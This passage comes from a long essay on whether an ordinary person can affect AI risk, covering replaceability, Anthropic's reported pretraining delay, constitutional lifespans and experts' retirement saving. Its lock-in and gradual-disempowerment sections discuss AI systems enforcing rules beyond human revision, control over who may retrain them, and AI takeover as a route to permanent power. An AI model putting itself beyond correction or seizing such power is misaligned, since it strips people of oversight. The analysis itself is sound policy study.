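People inside the companies can also attract attention. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that concerns about AI safety went mainstream after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and tweeted about it. Soon afterwards, Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown, which China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed as Cold War thinking. The resignation may have made it easier for Amodei to speak up, but he was also responding to the AI hacking incidents and might have done so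 anyway.

### Who would have done it anyway

If the nurse doesn't stuff envelopes on Tuesday, another volunteer might. Her effect is the difference between what happens with her help and without it, which can be much less than the work she does. Economists and career advisers call this problem replaceability.

How much one person can change matters a lot for AI safety researchers, because there are few of them and many people apply for their jobs. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. The total is probably much higher now. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from building more capable AI to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

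Suppose adding another 1,100 researchers would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Each would cut it by 1 in 110,000 on average, about 900 times as much as the nurse's 1 in 100 million. But if a new researcher gets a job that a runner-up would have done 90 percent as well, and the runner-up then leaves the field, she adds only a tenth as much, or 1 in 1.1 million. If the runner-up instead finds another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains nearly a whole extra researcher.

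Companies have the same problem. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined that things have about an 80 percent chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, unless it persuaded the others to stop too. If an industry-wide slowdown would raise the chance to 90 percent, Anthropic should stop only if it had more than a two-thirds chance of bringing one about. (Executives at any AI company would probably like to believe that they are the 80 percent option, so they should be suspicious of this argument.)

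### Six weeks at Anthropic

Even the head of a leading AI company may have less control over its progress than outsiders expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wanted better security and alignment first, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

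Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much lower estimate of the delay's effect. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so its staff can keep finding improvements to use when the big training run starts. Amodei agrees that this will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

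Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. This is only an experiment so far. Lifland estimates that if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. So a short wait that applies to every model could delay automation more than one longer pause.

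Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to test a 60-day wait. They found that it would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which would not be far behind.

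However, the 2 to 3 days measures only the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, not any benefit from the work Anthropic does in the meantime. According to UA.News, the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, where they are harder to steal. If that prevented one theft of a dangerous model, it could easily matter more than a three-day change in timing.

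The estimate also leaves out how other people respond. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on superintelligence. His announcement may make it easier to pass a law, but OpenAI might have published its proposal anyway. His strategy could also do harm. Amodei hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, but Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to stay ahead also encourages those rivals to race towards superintelligence.

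Outsiders can't even be sure how long the delay was. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. It still argues that there was a delay, because the company's share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

This case should make the nurse less hopeful about delaying AI by much, since even a six-week delay at a leading company may slow AI overall by only days. It is weaker evidence on whether people can change how companies secure and test their models, where a single fix might have a lasting effect.

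### A researcher, an official, a donor and a voter

A safety researcher may be able to influence an AI company before she does any research. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. It takes only an email, but the option is open only to people AI companies want to hire, which excludes a nurse, for example. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates will praise a practice to seem like a good fit, and that Anthropic's rivals will then overestimate how much it matters for recruitment.

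An official's influence probably varies a lot from week to week. A Senate aide might spend three years on AI without changing anything, and then write the definition that determines which companies a law covers. Someone else would have had the job if she hadn't taken it, but that person might not have known or cared much about AI. How replaceable she is therefore depends on what is unusual about her as well as on how many people applied.

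A donor can help without retraining, and can stop if the evidence changes. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates the median cost of changing one outcome in Congress at $58 million, including the value of volunteers' time. If a campaign group could use money equally well, the nurse's $200 a month would buy about a 1 in 24,000 chance of changing an outcome each year. The true chance is probably lower, since money can't simply replace letters from constituents who care. Her effect also depends on what the group would do without her. A large foundation might replace her donation at a well-known organisation, whereas $2,400 could pay for a small local group's meeting room for a year.

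The value of a presidential vote depends on where the voter lives, but a voter in any state could contact her state legislators, who may hear from hardly anyone about AI. On the Michigan estimate, one message has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of changing the outcome of a vote, roughly 130 times the chance for a message to Congress. A state law covers fewer people than a federal one, but it could still affect how large AI companies behave everywhere if they sell to customers in that state and the law lasts long enough.

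## Whether laws and institutions shaped now will last

Suppose the nurse's campaign succeeds, and in 2028 Congress passes a law requiring any AI system the army or police use to obey the courts. If a later Congress repeals the law in 2035 and powerful AI arrives in 2038, she has improved policing for only seven years. If the law is still in force in 2038, companies may train the systems that take over policing to obey the courts, which could make the law much harder to repeal.

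### How AI could keep a rule in force

So far, every law has depended on people to carry it out, and people die, change their minds and lose elections. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill explains how a government might use AI to avoid that dependence.

It would first train an AI system to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then put that system in charge of the police and army, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't. It would store copies of the system in several places so nobody could easily destroy them all. Later versions might drift as they learned, so it would reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

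Laws passed beforehand could set who may give such a system orders, what its makers must train it to refuse, and who may retrain it. The rules on retraining may matter most, because whoever can retrain the system can undo the other rules. If a president could retrain it alone, the nurse's law would last only until a president disliked it. If retraining required the approval of a court and two-thirds of Congress, the law might last for centuries, along with any mistakes in it. All this assumes engineers can reliably give AI the goals they intend, which they can't yet do.

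MacAskill takes much of the argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, a longer study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever human minds can.) They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are realistic afterwards. The feature can keep changing after it is locked in. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, but which country had won could still matter in the year 5000.

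A government could secure its power permanently in stages. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are fairly sure of the next 10 years use them to secure the following 20, and then use those to secure another 40. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, a regime would have about a 48 percent chance of getting through seven stages, or 1,270 years, but it would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk instead started at 10 percent and halved at every stage, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

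MacAskill thinks the American Founders may have influenced the very distant future. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted in a modified form. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, they could last much longer. But the Founders couldn't have foreseen this, and they were among the most powerful people in the country, so they are a poor precedent for an ordinary person with a little spare time.

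His overall estimate is more moderate than these examples suggest. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That would shrink the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, by only about 18 percent, so much would still be undecided in 2100.

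In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected to an earlier version of the argument. He thought it required a single power that kept its values stable and imposed them everywhere forever. He thought only a sudden AI takeover, which he considers unlikely, came close to producing such a power, and even that power would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. MacAskill's later essay describes some routes to lock-in that don't require a single ruler. Two countries could sign a treaty and have the AI systems in both armies enforce it, or defence could become so much easier than attack that every country kept what it had. These routes partly answer Hanson, though the treaty would require each side to inspect the other's AI far better than anyone can today.

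Some people who find lock-in plausible are uneasy about the evidence for it. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his own argument that this could be the most important century in history, and he described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are a useful comparison because they are meant to outlast the governments that write them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton recorded 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which only 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. They estimated that about 7 percent last less than two years, half have ended by year 18, and only 19 percent last 50 years. In a later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they put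 the median lifespan at 19 years, the same age at which Jefferson thought laws should expire.

Constitutions last longer in rich, stable countries. Their average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones later found a mean of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada, where the constitutions now in force were on average 105 years old. Even so, Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974 after 165 years.

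If 19 percent of constitutions survive for 50 years, their average risk of ending is about 3.3 percent a year. At that rate, practically none would last 1,000 years. An even chance of lasting that long would require a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent, nearly 50 times lower. MacAskill's scheme would therefore have to remove almost everything that has ended constitutions so far.

Elkins and colleagues trace most of these deaths to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows, often during a crisis. A coup roughly doubled a constitution's risk of death, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. He would probably have failed if Brazil's soldiers had been machines that obeyed only the constitution, but he might never have had to leave office if those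 machines had obeyed only him.

Constitutions that lasted tended to be flexible. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was hard to amend. Letting courts review laws cut the risk of a constitution ending by about 43 percent. These are estimates from a statistical model, and countries with flexible constitutions may differ in ways the model misses. Still, it makes sense that a leader who can change a rule legally has less reason to throw out the whole document.

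A constitution may survive for 50 years precisely because people keep changing what's in it, so its survival doesn't guarantee that any particular rule will last. Pinochet's constitution in Chile outlasted his dictatorship, but with large amendments. Mexico's 1917 ban on re-electing presidents is still in force, although an amendment loosened it between 1927 and 1933. Some rules also remain when a constitution is replaced. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. After an ordinary amendment, the correlation was 0.98. So the 17-year average lifespan of constitutions underestimates how long some rules last and overestimates it for others.

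### When a state no longer needs its people

A law can also lose its effect without being repealed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them. This dependence is most visible in elections, but governments also need workers to tax, officials to carry out decisions, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

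Powerful AI could remove these needs one at a time, without any AI system trying to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live largely on revenue from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore people they hardly tax. A government that taxed AI companies and used robots as police could ignore its citizens even more easily. People might still vote, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and hardly anyone would understand those laws well enough to object.

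Some remedies for lost wages could leave people with less political power. If AI took the nurse's job, a monthly payment from the government would keep her fed. But she would depend on that payment, and the government would no longer depend on her taxes, so she would have less power to protest if it later cut the payment.

Norway offers some hope, since it had democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. This suggests that the institutions a country builds beforehand can affect how it handles a windfall. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, schools and army, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that didn't need its people at all.

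Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they produce. They say such limits would "likely serve mostly as stopgaps". The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI may fall behind those that do. They also propose faster democratic processes and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

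*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That assumption matters because a slow decline would give voters years to notice and respond while their votes still had some influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion during that time. Voters would still probably find it easier to stop a decline that took 30 years than one that took three.

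MacAskill thinks AI could make rules last much longer than before, while Kulveit and colleagues think it could make them ineffective. Both could be right about different rules. If a law requires a human official to sign every decision about benefits, and AI writes the decisions, the official may sign 400 a day without reading them. The nurse's law on police robots wouldn't depend on an official's attention in the same way, because the robots would refuse illegal orders if their makers had trained them properly. She therefore has a reason to campaign for rules about whom AI systems obey, as well as rules about which forms a human must sign.

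### What forced labour in Peru left behind

A rule can affect people long after it ends. From 1573 the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. This system, the *mita*, ended in 1812. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) examined whether it still affected how people lived almost two centuries later.

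Dell compared places just inside the old mita boundary with places just outside it, because the Spanish had chosen highland areas near the mines and a comparison with the rest of Peru would have been misleading. She used only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where the two sides had similar altitudes and ethnic groups, and where tax records from just before 1573 showed no difference. Household consumption was about 25 percent lower on the mita side, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

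Dell also suggests how the damage persisted. The Spanish restricted large private estates in mita districts so that landowners wouldn't compete with the mines for workers. Outside the boundary, landowners with secure title built up estates and lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. Inside it, villages held land in common. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal landholding without giving peasants enforceable titles, and decades of land seizures and rebellions followed.

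Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, doubt that the statistics in this kind of research can support such confident conclusions. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so 250 towns may contain much less independent information than 250 separate cases would. To show this, Conley and Kelly repeatedly simulated 250 towns with a "historical" variable and an unrelated "modern" one. A standard test should find a link by chance about 5 percent of the time, but it found one in 38 percent of the simulations.

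They then re-ran one leading result from each of 30 published studies, correcting for this problem. Only two remained significant at the usual 5 percent level, and two more at 10 percent. Dell's result was significant only at the 19 percent level, meaning that a result at least as strong would turn up 19 percent of the time if the mita had no lasting effect.

Conley and Kelly stress that they aren't trying to disprove any individual study, and that a real effect may exist even if the data can't establish it. They also tested only one of Dell's results, presumably the one from the household survey, because it had 1,477 observations and the census of schoolchildren's heights covered every 6- to 9-year-old at school in the region. Dell says the survey has little statistical power and treats the height data as more robust. Her records of estates in 1689 and 1940 also make coincidence less likely,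 although comparisons between neighbouring districts could have the same statistical problem. The lasting effect of the mita therefore looks plausible, but less certain than it did from the original numbers.

Even if Dell is entirely right, her study supports only part of MacAskill's case, which requires effects that last and that people can predict well enough to aim for. The Spanish officials who drew the boundary wanted silver. They could hardly have known that their policy would affect roads and children's heights in the 21st century, let alone that large estates would leave their neighbours better off than common land did. A lasting effect that nobody could have predicted gives the nurse a reason to be careful about what she campaigns for, but it doesn't show which campaign to choose.

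The economic studies also have a selection problem, because economists tend to choose institutions that they suspect had lasting effects. Elkins and colleagues counted the failures as well, so their data are a better guide to what usually happens to a new institution.

### What has happened to AI laws so far

The European Union's AI Act shows how soon lawmakers can revise a major AI law. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

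But the same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. So legislators delayed one part of the law and extended another, which is roughly what the research on flexible constitutions predicts. The law passed in 2024, too recently to show whether any of it will last 50 years, but it does show that campaigners who win a vote may have to keep campaigning until the rule takes effect, and probably afterwards.

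The United States has fewer AI rules to postpone. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models cause certain kinds of unintended harm. The act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin around the end of 2028.

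### Three years, twenty years or never

A law that reaches the hand-off has to pass in time, survive until then, and affect how people build the AI systems that take over. The chance of all three is

$$P = P(\text{passes in time}) \times P(\text{survives}) \times P(\text{shapes the AI})$$

where each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose laws end at the same rate as constitutions, which have an even chance of lasting 18 years, or about a 3.8 percent chance of ending each year. If powerful AI arrives in three years, the nurse's law might have only a 10 percent chance of passing in time. But if it passed after one year, it would have about a 93 percent chance of surviving the next two. If AI arrives in 20 years, the law might have a 50 percent chance of passing, say after ten years, and then a 68 percent chance of surviving the next ten. If one in five surviving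 laws also shaped the AI systems, her overall chance would be about 2 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second. Apart from the survival rate, these numbers are guesses, and ordinary laws may end at a different rate than constitutions. But if AI comes soon, the main difficulty is probably getting a law passed at all, and the risk of losing it afterward hardly matters.

With three years left, changing existing institutions would make more sense than starting new ones, because a new regulator might still be hiring staff when the three years ended. Governments already sign contracts for military software, and they could specify in the next one who may give the system orders and who may retrain it. In Europe, companies would by then have had some practice in following the AI Act's high-risk duties, some of which would have applied for about two years and others for little more than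 one.

With 20 years, the medical AI inspectorate the nurse considered earlier would have time to open, make mistakes and correct them. Flexibility would be more valuable, because rules that Congress wrote in 2028 would probably fit the AI of 2046 badly. That favours Forethought's idea of giving new laws an expiry date, but this only helps if people still have the power to decide what comes next. If a law runs out in 2046 and the hand-off comes in 2038, AI systems, or the few people who control them, might choose its replacement. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by making a law expire before the hand-off seemed likely, or by keeping the old rules in force until an elected legislature agreed on new ones. The second option would also keep bad rules in force if the legislature couldn't agree.

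If powerful AI never arrives, no AI system will keep a law in place for thousands of years. Judging by the record of constitutions, most of what the nurse helps build will probably change beyond recognition within a few decades. That would disappoint a strong longtermist, but an inspectorate that caught dangerous errors in hospital software for 15 years would still have protected many patients. She could look for rules useful in all three cases. For example, her hospital could refuse to buy any AI system unless its own staff could overrule it, see why it had made a recommendation, and switch supplier if the company wouldn't fix a fault.

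## How people who expect catastrophe or upheaval live, and how they fare

The nurse could campaign for years without learning whether it helped, and she has to decide how to live in the meantime. Some people have expected AI to kill everyone for a decade or more. The way they save, work and cope gives her some idea of how such a belief affects people's lives, though it doesn't show whether the belief is true.

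### Six experts and their pensions

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how likely they thought a catastrophe was and what they were doing about retirement. The table combines their answers as reported by Mint and by Ημέρα in *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026).

| Expert | Risk from AI | Time span | What he does with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction unless humanity changes course | Next 100 years | Pays the maximum into his pension and avoids luxuries |
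| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime, with much of the risk in the next 2 to 20 years | Plans for retirement much as he would have anyway |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction | Next 10 years | Has paid nothing into his pension for about 10 years |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction | Possibly the next 5 years | Spends no time planning for retirement |
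| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction | Next several decades, with 5% in the next few years | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Covid-scale catastrophe quite likely without adequate precautions; extinction possible | Next 5 years for the Covid-scale catastrophe | Invests conservatively and has changed nothing |

Yampolskiy gives the highest estimate of the risk and saves as much as he can, while Soares gives a much lower one and saves nothing. But Yampolskiy's estimate covers a century and Soares's covers a decade. If humanity had a 50 percent chance of surviving each decade, its chance of surviving ten in a row would be about 0.1 percent, so a 50 percent risk per decade is almost the same forecast as a 99.9 percent risk per century. Neither man has said that the risk is constant, and Soares puts his above 50 percent, but they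 could agree fairly closely about the danger even though they make opposite decisions about saving.

Yampolskiy says that even a 99.9 percent chance of extinction leaves a 0.1 percent chance of survival, and in that case he would prefer not to be poor. A better argument for saving is that the 0.1 percent is the chance of humanity surviving until 2126, and he would need a pension before then. At an even chance of survival per decade, someone who retires in 20 years has a 25 percent chance of reaching retirement. On the simplest savings formula, that would justify saving 20 percent of a budget, whereas a 0.1 percent chance would justify only about 0.1 percent. Yampolskiy can also afford the maximum contribution, so he loses little if he never gets to spend it.

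Gleave gives the lowest estimate of extinction risk in the table, yet he has changed his finances more than Mowshowitz. He saves more because he fears that AI will take his job, so that estimate explains little of what he does. According to Dagens PS, he owns shares in companies that supply AI with computing power and memory chips, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Micron and SK Hynix, and keeps about half his investments in broad global index funds. If AI turns out to be unimportant, he expects to lose money on the shares but to have many years of wages to make up the loss. A similar bet would be riskier for the nurse if she might need the money in a bad year.

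People can buy AI shares without thinking AI is safe. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls it both perverse and sensible to invest in a technology its own makers fear, for much the same reason that Kaufman ignores AI in his personal plans. But an investor who dies in 2031 with $50,000 in AI shares could have spent that money on several good trips with her sister.

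The experts' beliefs seem to affect their careers more than their pensions. Krueger turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry to work on its dangers, and he chose not to have children. Soares took a large pay cut. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described Joshua Clymer, a student who had taken a gap year, spent part of it at the Center for AI Safety, and didn't expect to return to Columbia University. He had asked a former classmate why he was still studying computer science if GPT-4 meant there would be no jobs in it. However, journalists found all these people through their work on AI safety, and they would be much less likely to write about a worried accountant who never changed jobs.

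A journalist chose these six people, so we can't infer from them what AI researchers in general do, and both reports include warnings against copying them. But their cases do show that a high estimate of the risk doesn't commit anyone to a particular plan. Kirsch understands why some researchers stop saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is so uncertain and people can still influence it.

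### Why Soares and Yudkowsky don't save

Soares told a podcast in October 2026 that it looked to him "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). (A 401(k) is an American workplace pension account.) A year earlier, he had given a similar reason for not saving for retirement: "I just don't expect the world to be around". *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, by Tangermann, quotes that remark and reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doesn't expect humanity to be around by the time he retires either.

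But Soares may have other reasons for not saving. In *What does it do to your daily life*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that Soares left the tech industry in 2014 for a third of his previous salary. Many people who took such a cut would stop paying into a pension, whatever they thought about AI. Soares and Yudkowsky also say that their investments and other outside sources would support them if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age. They therefore say the question of whether they use a 401(k) is not "very informative".

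They're right about that. A rich person who stops saving risks very little, so her choice is weak evidence of how confident she is. The same choice by someone with no other assets would be stronger evidence, but she'd be taking a much bigger risk. The nurse is closer to that second person, so she shouldn't treat Soares's lack of contributions as advice.

Their critics often want them to risk more to show that they believe their forecast. *You can't really bet on doom* argues that people who want others to believe a forecast should act sensibly on it themselves, so someone convinced that everyone will die by 2030 shouldn't be saving for retirement or planning her children's careers. Others ask why Soares and Yudkowsky don't take out huge thirty-year loans if they expect never to have to repay them. The two reply that no bank would lend to someone who expected to die before repaying, and that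 they won't lie to get the money. Mowshowitz's warning about debt applies here too, since even at a 50 percent risk per decade, a borrower would have a one in eight chance of being alive after thirty years.

On the same podcast, Soares recalled a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis wrote that if the atomic bomb came, it should find people doing ordinary things such as playing tennis, rather than hiding. Soares wanted people to be lobbying their governments for treaties as well. He doesn't think extinction is inevitable. Sözcü's *Google mühendisi '10 yıl içinde hepimiz öleceğiz' diyerek kehanetini açıkladı* reports him as saying that all people can do is their best, while trying to live a good life. Soares is one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, yet he would probably tell the nurse to continue with both the choir and the campaign.

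### Fear of nuclear war

Economists have studied the savings of much larger groups who feared the end of the world. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) compared the American saving rate with the perceived threat of nuclear war since 1945. All his tests suggested that people saved much less when the threat was greater, but he didn't consider this conclusive. Taxes, pensions and the age of the population changed over the same years and could also have affected saving.

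Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 rich countries using surveys from 1981 to 1984 on how likely people thought a world war was. After he adjusted for other known influences on saving, a 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought war likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the net private saving rate.

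That effect is suspiciously large. Suppose the increase means that 10 more people in every 100 come to expect a war, that they have average incomes, and that nobody else changes. To lower the national rate by 4.1 points, those ten would each have to cut their saving by an amount equal to 41 percent of their income. Few people save that much, so most would have to spend their existing wealth or borrow heavily. It's more likely that countries where people feared war also differed in other ways that Slemrod couldn't measure, and 19 countries are too few to separate those influences well.

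Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990, when the Cold War was ending. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be spending down their savings. This held after Russett and Slemrod adjusted for many economic, demographic and psychological differences. Still, people weren't randomly assigned their fears. A person with little control over her life might both fear war and struggle to save, even if neither caused the other.

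The best evidence that expecting to die early changes behaviour comes from medicine. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several studies. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached different places at different times, and people whose life expectancy rose because of it saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

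Many people reason as Soares does and invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But a genetic test for Huntington's is far more reliable than any forecast about AI. And a Malawian farmer who expects to die young may still save for her children, while someone who expects extinction has nobody to leave the money to, and so might cut her saving further than these studies suggest.

### Five dollars before the end of the world

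Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, predicted that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. Before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues tested whether his followers really believed this by offering them a choice between money paid before 21 May and larger sums paid only afterwards (*The economics of faith*, 2016).

Nearly all of Camping's followers chose $5 immediately, even over $500 four weeks later. Seventh-day Adventists, who also await the Second Coming but hadn't accepted Camping's date, were willing to wait if the later payment was just a few dollars more than $5. Because 1 percent of $500 is $5, anyone who saw more than a 1 percent chance of collecting the $500 should have waited. The followers therefore acted as if they were at least 99 percent sure of his date. They might instead have distrusted the researchers, or felt that waiting would betray their faith. The Adventists'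 answers make general distrust a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out concern about betraying the faith.

The experiment involved only a few dozen people and small sums, and its findings apply to people who had already chosen to join a group with a fixed date for the end of the world. Small bets can reveal a belief that the world will end within days, but they would be almost useless for detecting a belief like Soares's. A 50 percent risk per decade is only about a 0.5 percent risk over four weeks, so he should value the delayed $500 at about $497 and take it, as would somebody who had never heard of AI risk.

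Some of Camping's followers also took much larger risks. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning of the date. He was in Times Square when the hour passed and nothing happened. Camping then moved the date to October. If Kaufman or Mowshowitz turned out to be as wrong as Fitzpatrick about when the world will change, they would still have their pensions.

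### What interest rates can reveal

If people expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon, they have less reason to save now. Fewer people would then lend money, and interest rates would rise. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that such beliefs should affect even assets not directly connected to AI, such as US government bonds. Bond prices combine the bets of investors with trillions of dollars, so they may be better evidence of what people believe than six interviews.

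Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from the standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

$$r=\rho+\delta+\eta g$$

Here *ρ* is how impatient people are and *g* is the expected growth of spending. As in Mogensen's savings model, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *η* is how fast extra spending loses its value. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent and *η* is 0.5. With no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 7 percent, roughly Soares's figure, would raise it to 9 percent. If investors expected no extinction risk but thought AI would raise growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 16 percent.

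Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were nowhere near that high when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 forum post. They thought investors might be right that powerful AI is unlikely for decades, or might be badly underestimating how soon it will come, and the nurse can't tell from interest rates which is true.

They also checked whether expected growth raises interest rates, using forecasts and bond data from as many as 89 countries. On average, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real interest rate about half a point higher. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in how rates changed. None of those countries expected anything like 30 percent growth, so applying the formula to growth that fast means extrapolating from small differences to an event nobody has seen.

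Other economists object to the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly gave people more of what they already buy, they might well spend more now because they expected to be richer later. But if it led to a treatment that added 50 healthy years of life, they might save as much as they could to afford it.

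People might also save to own a share of the AI economy. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which AI takes over workers' jobs and the income goes to households according to how much wealth they held when it was invented. Households then have a reason to build up wealth beforehand, much as Gleave does. Interest rates in that model still rise well before the AI arrives, but in a later model by Maresca they fall. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in the later model drops to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20.

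If one economist can use two reasonable models and find that interest rates rise in one and fall in the other when investors expect upheaval, low rates are weak evidence that investors expect an ordinary future. Rates are also a poor guide to how individuals live, since a few thousand frightened researchers emptying their pension accounts would hardly affect the bond market. And rates from 2023 can't reflect the forecasts of November 2026, which predict powerful AI much sooner.

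### Whether worry without influence makes people miserable

Legacy Branch claims that for people without leverage, a sense of duty produces only anxiety and burnout. To test this properly, researchers would have to give some worried people influence over the outcome and compare them with others who had none. The available studies are much less direct, and most are about illness or climate change.

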